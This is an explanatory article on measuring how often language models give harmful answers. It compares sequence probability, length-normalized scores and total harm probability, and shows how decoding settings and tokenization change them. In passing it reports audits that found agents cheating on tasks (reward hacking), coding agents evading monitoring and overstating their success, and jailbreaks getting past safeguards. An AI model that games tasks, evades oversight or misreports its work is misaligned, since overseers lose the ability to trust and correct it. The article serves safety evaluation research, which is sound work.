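# Which probability an audit should report for a harmful model answer

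## How a language model assigns probability to an answer, and what an audit asks

A safety audit of a language model estimates how often the model gives harmful answers. Developers run these audits before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent testers run their own. A language model assigns a probability to each of an enormous number of possible answers, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions on the thousandth try, so the auditor has to estimate how often the deployed system will give a harmful answer to a given query.

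"Query" here means the full input to the model, including the user's message and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions an operator places before every conversation. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harm. An audit of the model without the system prompt and an audit of the product can therefore give different rates for the same user message.

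### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, part of a rare word, or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can write, typically tens of thousands. Given the query and the answer so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and together are called the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

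The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule of probability. Write x for the query and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the answer's tokens. Then

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) describe generation as a tree in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. Each partial answer is a node, each possible next token is a branch with its own probability, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities on the branches leading to it. An auditor who can see the token probabilities can therefore compute the probability of any particular answer without generating text. The last factor should be the probability of the end token; otherwise, the product is the probability that an answer begins with those words.

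An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. The number of possible answers also grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. That is too many to list, so any quantity that sums over many answers has to be estimated.

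Many current models write a chain of reasoning before the answer that the user sees. If the judge of harm looks only at the final answer, the probability of that answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, so one pass through the chain rule no longer gives it. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. The outcome of an agent's run also depends on what the tools return, which the model's probabilities do not cover.

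### The judge, and three candidate numbers

Token probabilities don't show whether an answer is harmful, so an audit also needs a judge. This can be a person, a classifier, a keyword rule or a second language model that takes the query and the answer and labels the answer harmful or not. The simplest label is 1 or 0, but it is often based on a finer score, and somebody has to choose a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. With a cut-off of 0.5, their rates would have been the same or higher. For agents, the label applies to conduct. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited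 action to reach the task's goal. Judges make mistakes, but the definitions that follow assume that the labels are correct.

An auditor could report any of three numbers for a query:

- The sequence probability is the probability that the model produces, token for token, one harmful answer that the auditor wrote out in advance (the reference answer).
- The length-normalized score is the geometric mean of the reference answer's token probabilities, which removes most of the penalty for length.
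- The total probability adds up many answers, and it comes in a narrow form, the meaning probability, which covers every answer that says the same thing as the reference answer, and a wide form, the harm probability, which covers every answer that the judge would call harmful.

A toy example gives them values. Let X and Y stand for two pieces of harmful advice. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.95, "Use" with probability 0.04 or "Try" with probability 0.01. After "Sorry", the answer ends. After "Use" comes X (0.5), Y (0.3) or "caution" (0.2), and after "Try" comes X (0.6), Y (0.2) or "rest" (0.2). The answer then ends, and the end token does not count towards length.

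The auditor's reference answer is "Use X". Its sequence probability is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020. "Try X" gives the same advice and has probability 0.006, so the meaning probability is 0.026. "Use Y" and "Try Y" are harmful too, and they bring the harm probability to 0.040. The length-normalized score is the square root of 0.020, about 0.14.

Whenever the reference answer is harmful, the same ordering holds:

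sequence probability ≤ meaning probability ≤ harm probability.

Each sum contains the one before it, because the reference answer is one of the answers with its meaning, and those answers are among the harmful ones. The second step can fail if the judge treats paraphrases differently, for example by passing "Try X" and condemning "Use X". The sequence probability is therefore only a lower bound on the harm probability, which can be high even when the sequence probability is low.

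The length-normalized score is never lower than the sequence probability, because the geometric mean of numbers between 0 and 1 is at least as large as their product, but it otherwise has no fixed place in this ordering. In the toy example, it is more than three times the harm probability. But if a model gives harmful advice 90% of the time in thousands of different wordings, the score for any one wording might be 0.3, far below the harm probability of 0.9.

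### Decoding settings

All of these values are for software that draws each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Deployed systems often draw tokens differently. The rules that turn token probabilities into text are called decoding settings, and the most familiar is temperature. At temperature T, the software raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly.

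Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, while top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token at each step, so each query has one fixed answer.

Here is the toy model again under six settings. Every row uses the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

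| Decoding settings | Sequence probability | Meaning probability | Harm probability | Length-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.14 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.034 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.16 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
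| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm probability rises about a hundredfold between temperature 0.5 and temperature 2. With top-p truncation at 0.9 it drops to exactly zero, because "Sorry" alone has 95% of the probability at the first step and the software discards the other two openings. Top-k truncation with k = 2 makes the reference answer slightly more likely, because it gains some of the discarded tokens' probability. The harm probability is therefore defined only for a combination of weights, query and decoding settings.

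The ordering of the measures holds within each row of the table but can fail between rows. For example, the sequence probability at temperature 1 is 0.020, more than ten times the harm probability at temperature 0.5. An auditor can easily compare across rows by mistake. Scoring a reference answer from the model's raw token probabilities gives its probability at temperature 1 without truncation, but the product may run at another setting. The result may then exceed the product's harm probability, so the auditor can't rely on it as a lower bound.

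### What audits report now

Most published figures are rates. The auditor collects answers, a judge labels them, and the report gives the harmful share. This share estimates the probability of harm, averaged over the queries the auditor chose. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic described "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". A harmless response rate is one minus the harmful share. The card for Mythos 5.1 also compares rates, and reports that the model gave undesirable responses to such requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

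Reports on agents use rates too. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The benchmark's metric is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

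Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. Five runs are plenty to distinguish a model that cheats in half its runs from one that hardly ever does, but far too few to distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand in any given variant. Even at one in a hundred, five runs will show no cheating about 95% of the time. Pooling the scenarios helps, but the intervals stay wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A mean can also hide large differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

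For its tests of chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attack attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The figures are 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks are jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's refusals, so these rates apply to hostile queries and should not be compared with rates for plain ones.

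Raw counts help readers judge how precise a rate is. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% and GPT-5.5's 11.4% both fall within it, so the order of the three models could easily be due to chance.

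Benchmarks of harmful requests usually report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response, and auditors commonly decode one answer per prompt. Angell and colleagues describe existing evaluations as taking one output per input, or a few. They measured how much results depend on this choice, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without jailbreaks. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9%.

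The 74.0% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not a harm probability, and even a judge with a very small false-alarm rate could have added some requests by mistake. The experiment does show that a greedy answer is weak evidence about the sampled ones. Kapoor and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They built a tree of likely continuations for each of 100 harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench, had a judge label the end of each branch, and added up the probability of the harmful ones. All four of their models had a greedy attack success rate of 0%, but the harmful probability in the tree was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Their method drops unlikely branches without rescaling the rest, so these totals leave out any harm on the dropped branches.

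Some auditors count harm in real use instead of running benchmark queries. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely evaded monitoring in around 2% of them and severely misrepresented their success in a similar share. These rates reflect the system prompts, decoding settings and requests that people actually used. Auditors cannot use them to find the harm probability of any one query, because hardly any real session occurs twice.

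None of these rates requires a reference answer, but researchers have used one when sampling would take too much compute. To forecast a model's worst behaviour in deployment, Jones and colleagues (2025) needed a harm probability for every query in their evaluation set. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team noted how much compute it would take to estimate those probabilities by sampling, and used the sequence probability of one handcrafted answer as a proxy.

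## The case for the probability of one exact answer

Of the three numbers, the sequence probability is the easiest to compute. The auditor appends the reference answer to the query and runs the model once over the combined text. At every position, the auditor looks up the probability that the model gives to the next token of the reference answer. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the logarithm of the sequence probability, q:

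log q = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

For "Use X" in the toy model, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −3.22 and −0.69, which sum to −3.91, the logarithm of 0.020. Auditors add logarithms because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. The auditor supplies every token instead of sampling any from the model, a procedure researchers call teacher forcing.

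A model can score an existing answer in one run because the text is already complete and all its positions can be processed in parallel. Generating an answer takes a separate run for each token. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, timed both on Llama and Gemma models and found that scoring's speed advantage grows as the text gets longer.

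An auditor can also score an answer under the product's decoding settings. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the decoding rule to each next-token distribution before looking up the token's probability. This avoids the mismatch between raw scores and the product's settings, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which an outsider may not have.

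### Exact, cheap and a lower bound

Scoring one exact answer involves no chance, so two auditors with the same weights, query format and settings will get the same number, apart from rounding. Scoring also measures a probability of one in a trillion as easily as one in ten. Sampling is much less precise for the same money. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability 0.01 at least once, and about 100,000 to estimate a probability of 0.001 reliably.

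Scoring also needs no classifier to judge harm, because the auditor decides once, when writing the reference answer, that it is harmful. This avoids false alarms, which matters when the true rate of harm is lower than a classifier's error rate.

The probability of one exact harmful answer, q, is a lower bound on the probability of harm, so a high value is conclusive. If q is 0.05, the model gives a harmful answer at least 5% of the time. The bound holds only if the auditor scores a complete answer, including the end token, under the product's settings. Many attacks on language models aim for an opening phrase such as "Sure, here is", but a model can write that phrase and then "recover" with a safe answer, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations. The probability of a harmful-sounding opening can therefore be higher than the probability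 of harm.

### When the harm is one exact string

For some harms, an auditor wants the sequence probability. A leaked password or access key is useful to a thief only if every character is right, so there are no other wordings to count. Verbatim copying of training text is similar, and most of the theory comes from research on it.

The usual test for memorized text is called discoverable extraction. The auditor splits a training document into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly. The result is a yes or a no. Hayes and colleagues replaced it with (n, p)-discoverable extraction, which asks whether a user who tries n times will get the suffix at least once with probability p or more. If one try succeeds with probability q, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The text is therefore (n, p)-extractable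 when

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

One example is a 50-token passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding reproduces the first 36 tokens but gets the next one wrong, because the correct token is the model's second choice. Under the usual test, the passage would count as safe. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the probability q of producing the exact passage in one try is 0.162. A user would need about six tries on average to get an exact copy, and 14 tries give a better than 90% chance of at least one.

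To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 answers for each of 250 passages and found that the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. They then scored 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while the (n, p) rate levelled off at 9.04% for large n. The two tests also ranked Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, similar models with the same training data, in opposite orders. Pythia had the higher greedy rate, but GPT-Neo had the higher (n, p) rate at every n.

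Tools for this kind of scoring already exist. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing toolkit from Meta that takes prompts and verbatim targets and returns token-level scores. Hayes and colleagues suggest that future research could apply their measure to any target text, including harmful content. The formula would stay the same, but harmful advice can usually be worded in more than one way.

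### A stand-in for harmful advice

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, explained why they let the sequence probability stand in for the harm probability in their forecasts. Their queries concerned 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and they had a model write 100,000 queries for each. They considered three proxies, which are easy to compare in the toy model:

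- The probability of a specific output is the sequence probability of one handwritten sentence. For "Use X" it is 0.020.
- The keyword probability is the probability of the sentence's most informative word, given the query and the words before it. For X after "Use" it is 0.5.
- The share of useful outputs is the fraction of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. For X it is 0.026, because "Try X" now counts too.

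The keyword probability is one factor in the product that gives the sequence probability, so it is always at least as large. It takes just as little compute. But it is calculated as if the model had already written "Use", which the toy model does only 4% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that it suits settings where attackers can prefill the answer, meaning they write its first words and the model continues from there.

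Jones and colleagues describe the third proxy as closer to what they wanted to measure, but say it takes a lot of computation. At 100 sampled answers per query, their full set of queries would have required up to 190 million answers. The proxy's keyword rule is also crude, since it counts a refusal that names the ingredient as a success. For most experiments they used the two proxies that a single run can compute, because they wanted to test a forecasting method with little computation.

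The researchers acknowledged that the probability of one specific output excludes other equally correct answers. In their example, it excludes a sentence that names the same two ingredients in the opposite order. They therefore repeated part of the study on Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually sampling 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts were still accurate. This supports the forecasting method, but it does not show that the sequence probability of any one query is close to its harm probability.

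### Length, wording and tokenization

The most obvious problem is that the probability of an exact answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each token has probability 0.9, a 20-token answer has probability 0.12 and a 200-token answer has probability 7 in 10 billion. The second figure is correct, but we can learn almost nothing about harm from it, because the model might give the same advice in other words one time in a billion or nine times in ten. Queries with longer reference answers will also look safer. The reference sentences in Jones and colleagues' study have at most 14 words, but the probabilities of full sentences were still so small that the team switched to keywords for one of its forecasts.

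This problem doesn't arise for memorized text, because the model is nearly certain of each token. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for a 50-token passage to reach a probability of 0.001, its tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 0.87. Ordinary writing rarely reaches that average. When Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 emails that were not in Pythia 2.8B's training data, only 0.3% were extractable with probability 0.9 after 500,000 tries, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The measure is therefore good at identifying memorized text, but a low score is normal for any long answer that the model would have to compose.

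If a model reasons before it answers, a single run does not give q. An auditor can estimate q by sampling many chains of reasoning, computing the probability of the reference answer after each one, and averaging the results. This estimate has sampling error.

The choice of wording causes a different kind of error. Nearly all the target answers in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, begin with "Sure, here". To test how natural this opening is for different models, Beyer and colleagues used a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. They measured the loss (the average negative log-probability per token) of a reply that began "Sure, here's a blog post". The loss differed widely between models and was extremely high for many safety-tuned versions. Because the request was harmless, these differences can only reflect style. Beyer and colleagues think the safety training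 probably used similar phrases as examples of what to avoid.

Small differences in loss have a large effect on q. For a phrase of 20 tokens, raising the loss per token by 1 divides the sequence probability by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. A model could look hundreds of millions of times safer than another because it is less likely to start its answer with "Sure".

Tokenization raises a more technical objection, and usually a smaller one. The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. "Tokens" can be "Tok" + "ens" or "Tok" + "en" + "s", for example, and Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their own abstract. A scoring run normally covers only the canonical tokenization, which is the split that the model's tokenizer produces. It misses the probability of the other splits, though this is typically small, as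 *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains. Geh and colleagues proved that computing the exact total probability over all splits is #P-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

The probability missed by counting only one tokenization is usually small. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the total over all tokenizations for two models. Using the total usually changed the log-probability by less than 0.5%, but by 1–2% for unusual text and long, complex words. If log q is −20, a 2% change raises q by a factor of about 1.5, which is negligible next to the effects of length and wording.

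The error can be much larger for single words. Geh and colleagues found one rare word for which the canonical tokenization had only 0.0004 of the total probability, while another split had 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical tokenization would make the probability of a reference answer containing that word about 2,500 times too low. Answers about obscure substances may well contain such words, so auditors should check them. This takes little compute, because the auditor can add the probabilities of several tokenizations, and any such partial sum is still a lower bound, as Pohl and colleagues note.

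Invisible tokens can also distort a score. Llama 2 starts every response with a whitespace token that its tokenizer does not add automatically. Beyer and colleagues ran an attack that searches for inputs that make a target answer more likely. It succeeded on 91% of requests when the target included this token and on 63% when it did not. A reference answer without the token would get a low score for the same reason.

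### Can more reference answers rescue it?

A defender of the sequence probability can accept all this and propose scoring several reference answers. The probabilities of different complete answers can be added, so the sum is still exact. It is also still a lower bound on the harm probability, and a closer one than the probability of any single answer.

Cooper and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. They used a form of beam search to estimate the probability that a model reproduces a training passage with at most five token edits. At each step, the method keeps the 20 most probable partial texts and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. After 50 tokens it has up to 800 texts with exact probabilities, and it adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. This takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For a passage from *The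 Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B has a probability of 0.143 of producing the exact text and at least 0.716 of producing it with at most five edits. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the book were below the threshold of 0.001 when only the exact text counted, but above it when close variants were included. Of these, 1,289 had an exact-text probability of zero, sometimes because of a difference as small as a space after a dash.

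Even for copied text, the probability of the exact string can miss most of the risk. Adding the probabilities of nearly identical texts recovers much of it, because memorization concentrates the probability on a small number of them. The probability of harmful advice in a model's own words is usually spread over more wordings. If an answer has thousands of wordings with a probability of 7 in 10 billion each, summing over a thousand reference answers gives a total of only 7 in 10 million.

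A search also makes a judge necessary again. Cooper and colleagues could count edits because they knew the original text, but inserting the single word "never" can turn dangerous advice into a warning. Kapoor and colleagues' tree search found a substantial total probability of harmful answers for Mistral-7B, but it needed a judge to label every branch. The auditor is then estimating the harm probability, and the sequence probability is just a step in the calculation.

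The other defence is to compare only checkpoints of one model, which are versions saved at different points in its training. With the same reference answer and tokenizer throughout, length affects every score in the same way, and the auditor looks only at the change. This avoids differences between developers' styles, but training can change a model's style too. Beyer and colleagues found the high losses in models that had gone through safety training, which is the kind of change a checkpoint comparison should evaluate. If the training taught a model to avoid "Sure, here", its score would improve even if it gave the same harmful advice under a different opening.

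The auditor can catch some of this with a control, by scoring harmless answers with the same opening and format, on harmless requests, at every checkpoint. If their probabilities fall as much as those of the harmful reference answers, the model's style has probably changed. If only the harmful answers' probabilities fall, the model may have become safer, or it may have switched to a harmful wording the auditor did not think of. A rise is easier to interpret. If q goes from one in a billion to 0.05, the newer checkpoint gives harmful answers to that query at least 5% of the time.

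## The case for length-normalized scores

The length-normalized score removes most of the sequence probability's penalty on long answers by averaging over the tokens. For a reference answer of T tokens with sequence probability q, the score s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

s = q^(1/T).

Its logarithm is the average log-probability per token:

log s = (1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)].

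For "Use X" in the toy model, the log-probabilities of −3.22 and −0.69 average to −1.96, which gives a score s of 0.14. Two other common quantities, the loss (−log s) and the perplexity (1/s), are equivalent to s. "Use X" has a perplexity of about 7, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it had picked each token from seven equally likely ones. All three quantities come from the same single scoring run as q.

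### Where the correction comes from

Machine translation systems and other text generators often compare several candidate outputs and return the one with the highest score. If the score is a sum of log-probabilities, a translation that leaves out half the sentence can score highest because it has fewer negative terms. According to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), early sequence-generation researchers noticed this bias and introduced length normalization to counteract it.

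Answer length also causes problems for researchers who estimate a model's uncertainty. They want a score that predicts whether an answer is correct, and "Paris" should not score higher than "It's Paris" just because it is shorter. Malinin and Gales popularized length normalization for this purpose in 2020, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) recounts.

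Multiple-choice benchmarks brought length normalization into ordinary model testing. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, it scored each answer option as a continuation of the question and took the highest-scoring option as the model's choice. Ranking by raw probability can heavily favour short options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running benchmarks, compared four ways of scoring the options on 15 models and ten benchmarks. In the table, q₀ is the probability of the same option after the prompt "Answer:", without the question.

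| Method | Score | Benchmarks for which Gu and colleagues recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | log q | 2 |
| Division by tokens | log q / number of tokens | 0 |
| Division by characters | log q / number of characters | 5 |
| Unconditional baseline | log q − log q₀ | 3 |

Dividing by characters, or by bytes (the units in which computers store text), gives every model the same divisor for the same answer, while token counts depend on the model's tokenizer. Gu and colleagues preferred dividing by characters for five benchmarks, mainly because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy with little computation. But on yes/no questions, some models do slightly better with it only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

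Subtracting an unconditional baseline corrects for unusual wording. A model may rate "Whirlpool bath" below "Bathtub" because the phrase is rare, even when it is the right answer. In an audit, the correction might also help with a model that avoids "Sure, here" whatever the request. But the resulting score measures how much the query raises an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. Suppose one harmful answer has probability 10⁻³ with or without the query, and another has 10⁻¹² with it and 10⁻²⁰ without. The first scores 0 and the second 18.4, although the first is a billion times likelier.

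Benchmark designers can choose between these methods by checking which one picks the right option most often. An audit of harm has no answer key and no closed list of options. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes multiple choice as a way around a basic difficulty: a model can express the same idea in many wordings. On a question with four options, a score only has to put them in the right order, but an auditor usually wants to know how often something happens.

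### What the score does well

An auditor may have a 15-token reference answer for one query and a 300-token answer for another. Ranking the queries by sequence probability would mostly rank them by length. The normalized score puts both answers on one scale and keeps differences caused by wording small enough to read easily. If the average loss on a 20-token phrase rises by one nat per token, its sequence probability falls by a factor of almost 500 million, but its normalized score falls by a factor of only 2.7.

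The score is also useful when sampling finds no harm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on a small dataset of narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples, so a sampled rate could not have shown whether it was moving towards or away from them. Nadaf instead tracked a margin, the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned one. Nadaf matched the two answers in length instead of dividing by length, but the advantage is the same. The judge scoring the answers also used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate of misaligned answers mostly depended on how often it gave one particular score.

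Log-probabilities are also differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a tiny change to the model's weights would change the score. This calculation isn't possible with a count of harmful answers. Nadaf used this calculation to predict, before any training, how the first training step would move the margin. A step on insecure code raised it more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how the margin actually moved during training, up to 375 steps later. However, a step on harmless chat data pointed even more strongly towards the misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did, so a rise in the margin alone doesn't show that the training data is harmful.

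The clearest use is tracking one model between checkpoints. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial tips and one on recommendations about extreme sports. They had 69 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and calculated

S = log s(misaligned answer) − log s(aligned answer).

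The shift, ΔS, is the fine-tuned model's S minus the original model's. On 50 of the prompts, the average shift was between 0.41 and 0.47, and each fine-tuned model had a positive shift on at least 49 of them. On ten other prompts, the average was about 0.29, and nine of the ten shifts were positive. A shift of 0.45 means that the ratio of the misaligned answer's score to the aligned answer's score grew by a factor of about 1.6.

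Because the text stays fixed, any change in S must come from a change in the model. Haseeb and Tahir used this to study three attention heads, components that move information between tokens. They transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, the transplants reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on S. Sampled answers would have differed from run to run, so they would have needed many samples to detect effects this small.

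In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the score to study what models know. They averaged the normalized probability of the correct answer over sets of questions for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. As expected, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged higher on academic facts from its training data (0.63) than on news from after its release (0.28). Scores are harder to compare between models, because the 13-billion-parameter model averaged only 0.30 on the academic questions although it answered more of them correctly. Asking the smallest model to reason first raised its score on the news questions to 0.53, while its accuracy fell slightly. Ye and colleagues scored those answers after the model's written reasoning, so the 0.28 and the 0.53 depend on different preceding text.

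### Why the score is not a frequency

A score of 0.14 does not mean a 14% chance, because the scores of all possible answers do not sum to one as their probabilities do. In the toy model, the scores of the seven possible answers sum to 1.46. The total can be far larger for longer answers. If a model picked each of 20 tokens with equal probability from 1,000 candidates, it would have 10⁶⁰ possible answers with a score of 0.001 each, and these scores would sum to 10⁵⁷.

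Dividing every score by the total would give a proper probability distribution, as *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) explains, but the software does not sample from that distribution. "Use X" would get 0.097, almost five times its real probability. This matters less for ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) describes a method for estimating uncertainty that still works well with normalized scores, especially on long answers, though the method can then no longer be interpreted in terms of the chance that two sampled answers coincide.

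Normalization discards the answer's length, which an auditor needs to work out how often the answer occurs. If every token has probability 0.9, a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer both score 0.9, although the model is about 170 million times more likely to produce the short one. An auditor who reports a score s should also report the token count T, so that readers can recover the answer's probability, q = s^T.

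Predictable filler can raise an answer's length-normalized score while making the whole answer less likely. An answer with ten tokens of harmful content, each with probability 0.1, has a score of 0.1. Adding 90 tokens of boilerplate, each with probability 0.99, raises the score to 0.79 but reduces the probability of the whole answer by more than half.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found this effect in recommender systems that generate product titles. The model may only write titles from a catalogue, so after the first few words of a long title there is often just one way to continue, and the remaining tokens have probabilities close to 1. The system recommended too many products with short titles without normalization, and too many with long titles when normalization was used. Li and colleagues fixed this by changing how they measured length, so that a token counted for more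 when there were more valid continuations at that point. Their fix would make no difference for an ordinary chatbot, because it can choose from its whole vocabulary at every step and every token would get the same weight.

Bakman and colleagues propose weighting tokens by meaning. If a model answers "Mars is the Red Planet" to a question about which planet has that name, "Mars" matters most, but ordinary normalization gives every token equal weight. Their method spreads half of the weight evenly and uses a second model to distribute the other half according to each phrase's importance. An auditor could use this to make the name of a dangerous ingredient count for more than the words around it. The keyword probability in Jones and colleagues' forecasts is the extreme case, with all the weight on one word, but none of these weightings turns the score into a frequency.

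A length-normalized score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the harm probability. If a 200-token harmful answer scores 0.9 and the model otherwise refuses, the harm probability is more than a billion times smaller than the score. If a model spreads its harmful advice over many wordings, the score is lower than the harm probability.

### Length bias moves into the tokenizer

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) argues that normalization makes length bias depend on the tokenizer rather than removing it. The paper's tokenizer splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" whole. Suppose two sentences differ only in that word and both have a total log-probability of −20. The one with "even" has 10 tokens and averages −2.0, while the one with "only" has 11 and averages about −1.8. The sentence with "only" therefore scores as more natural, although both are equally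 likely.

Sindlinger and colleagues' results show how much the choice of score can matter. They trained small models and tested whether each preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones. One test used 100 pairs like "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore", in which the correct sentence is often longer. The model with the least training data preferred the correct sentence in 34% of pairs by summed log-probability and in 81% by normalized score. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to get the rule backwards by the first measure but to have largely learned it by the second. The researchers also trained models on data that excluded sentences with words like "anymore". The largest of these models still preferred the correct sentence in 91% of pairs by normalized score, compared with 54% by summed log-probability. They attribute such results to the extra length of the correct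 sentence.

An audit that compares developers has the same problem. Suppose two models each give a reference answer a probability of 10⁻¹², but one tokenizer splits it into 40 tokens and the other into 50. The scores are 0.50 and 0.58, so the second model looks more dangerous. Dividing by characters fixes this, because both models then have the same divisor, but filler can still raise the score.

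### Reading only the differences

Defenders of the score can accept all of this and reply that an auditor should compare the scores of a harmful and a harmless answer to the same query, as Haseeb and Tahir did. The auditor would look only at the difference, or at how it changes during training, and would not read either score as a rate. This answers part of the objection, because the query and the tokenizer are the same for both answers, and general changes in how the model writes partly cancel out.

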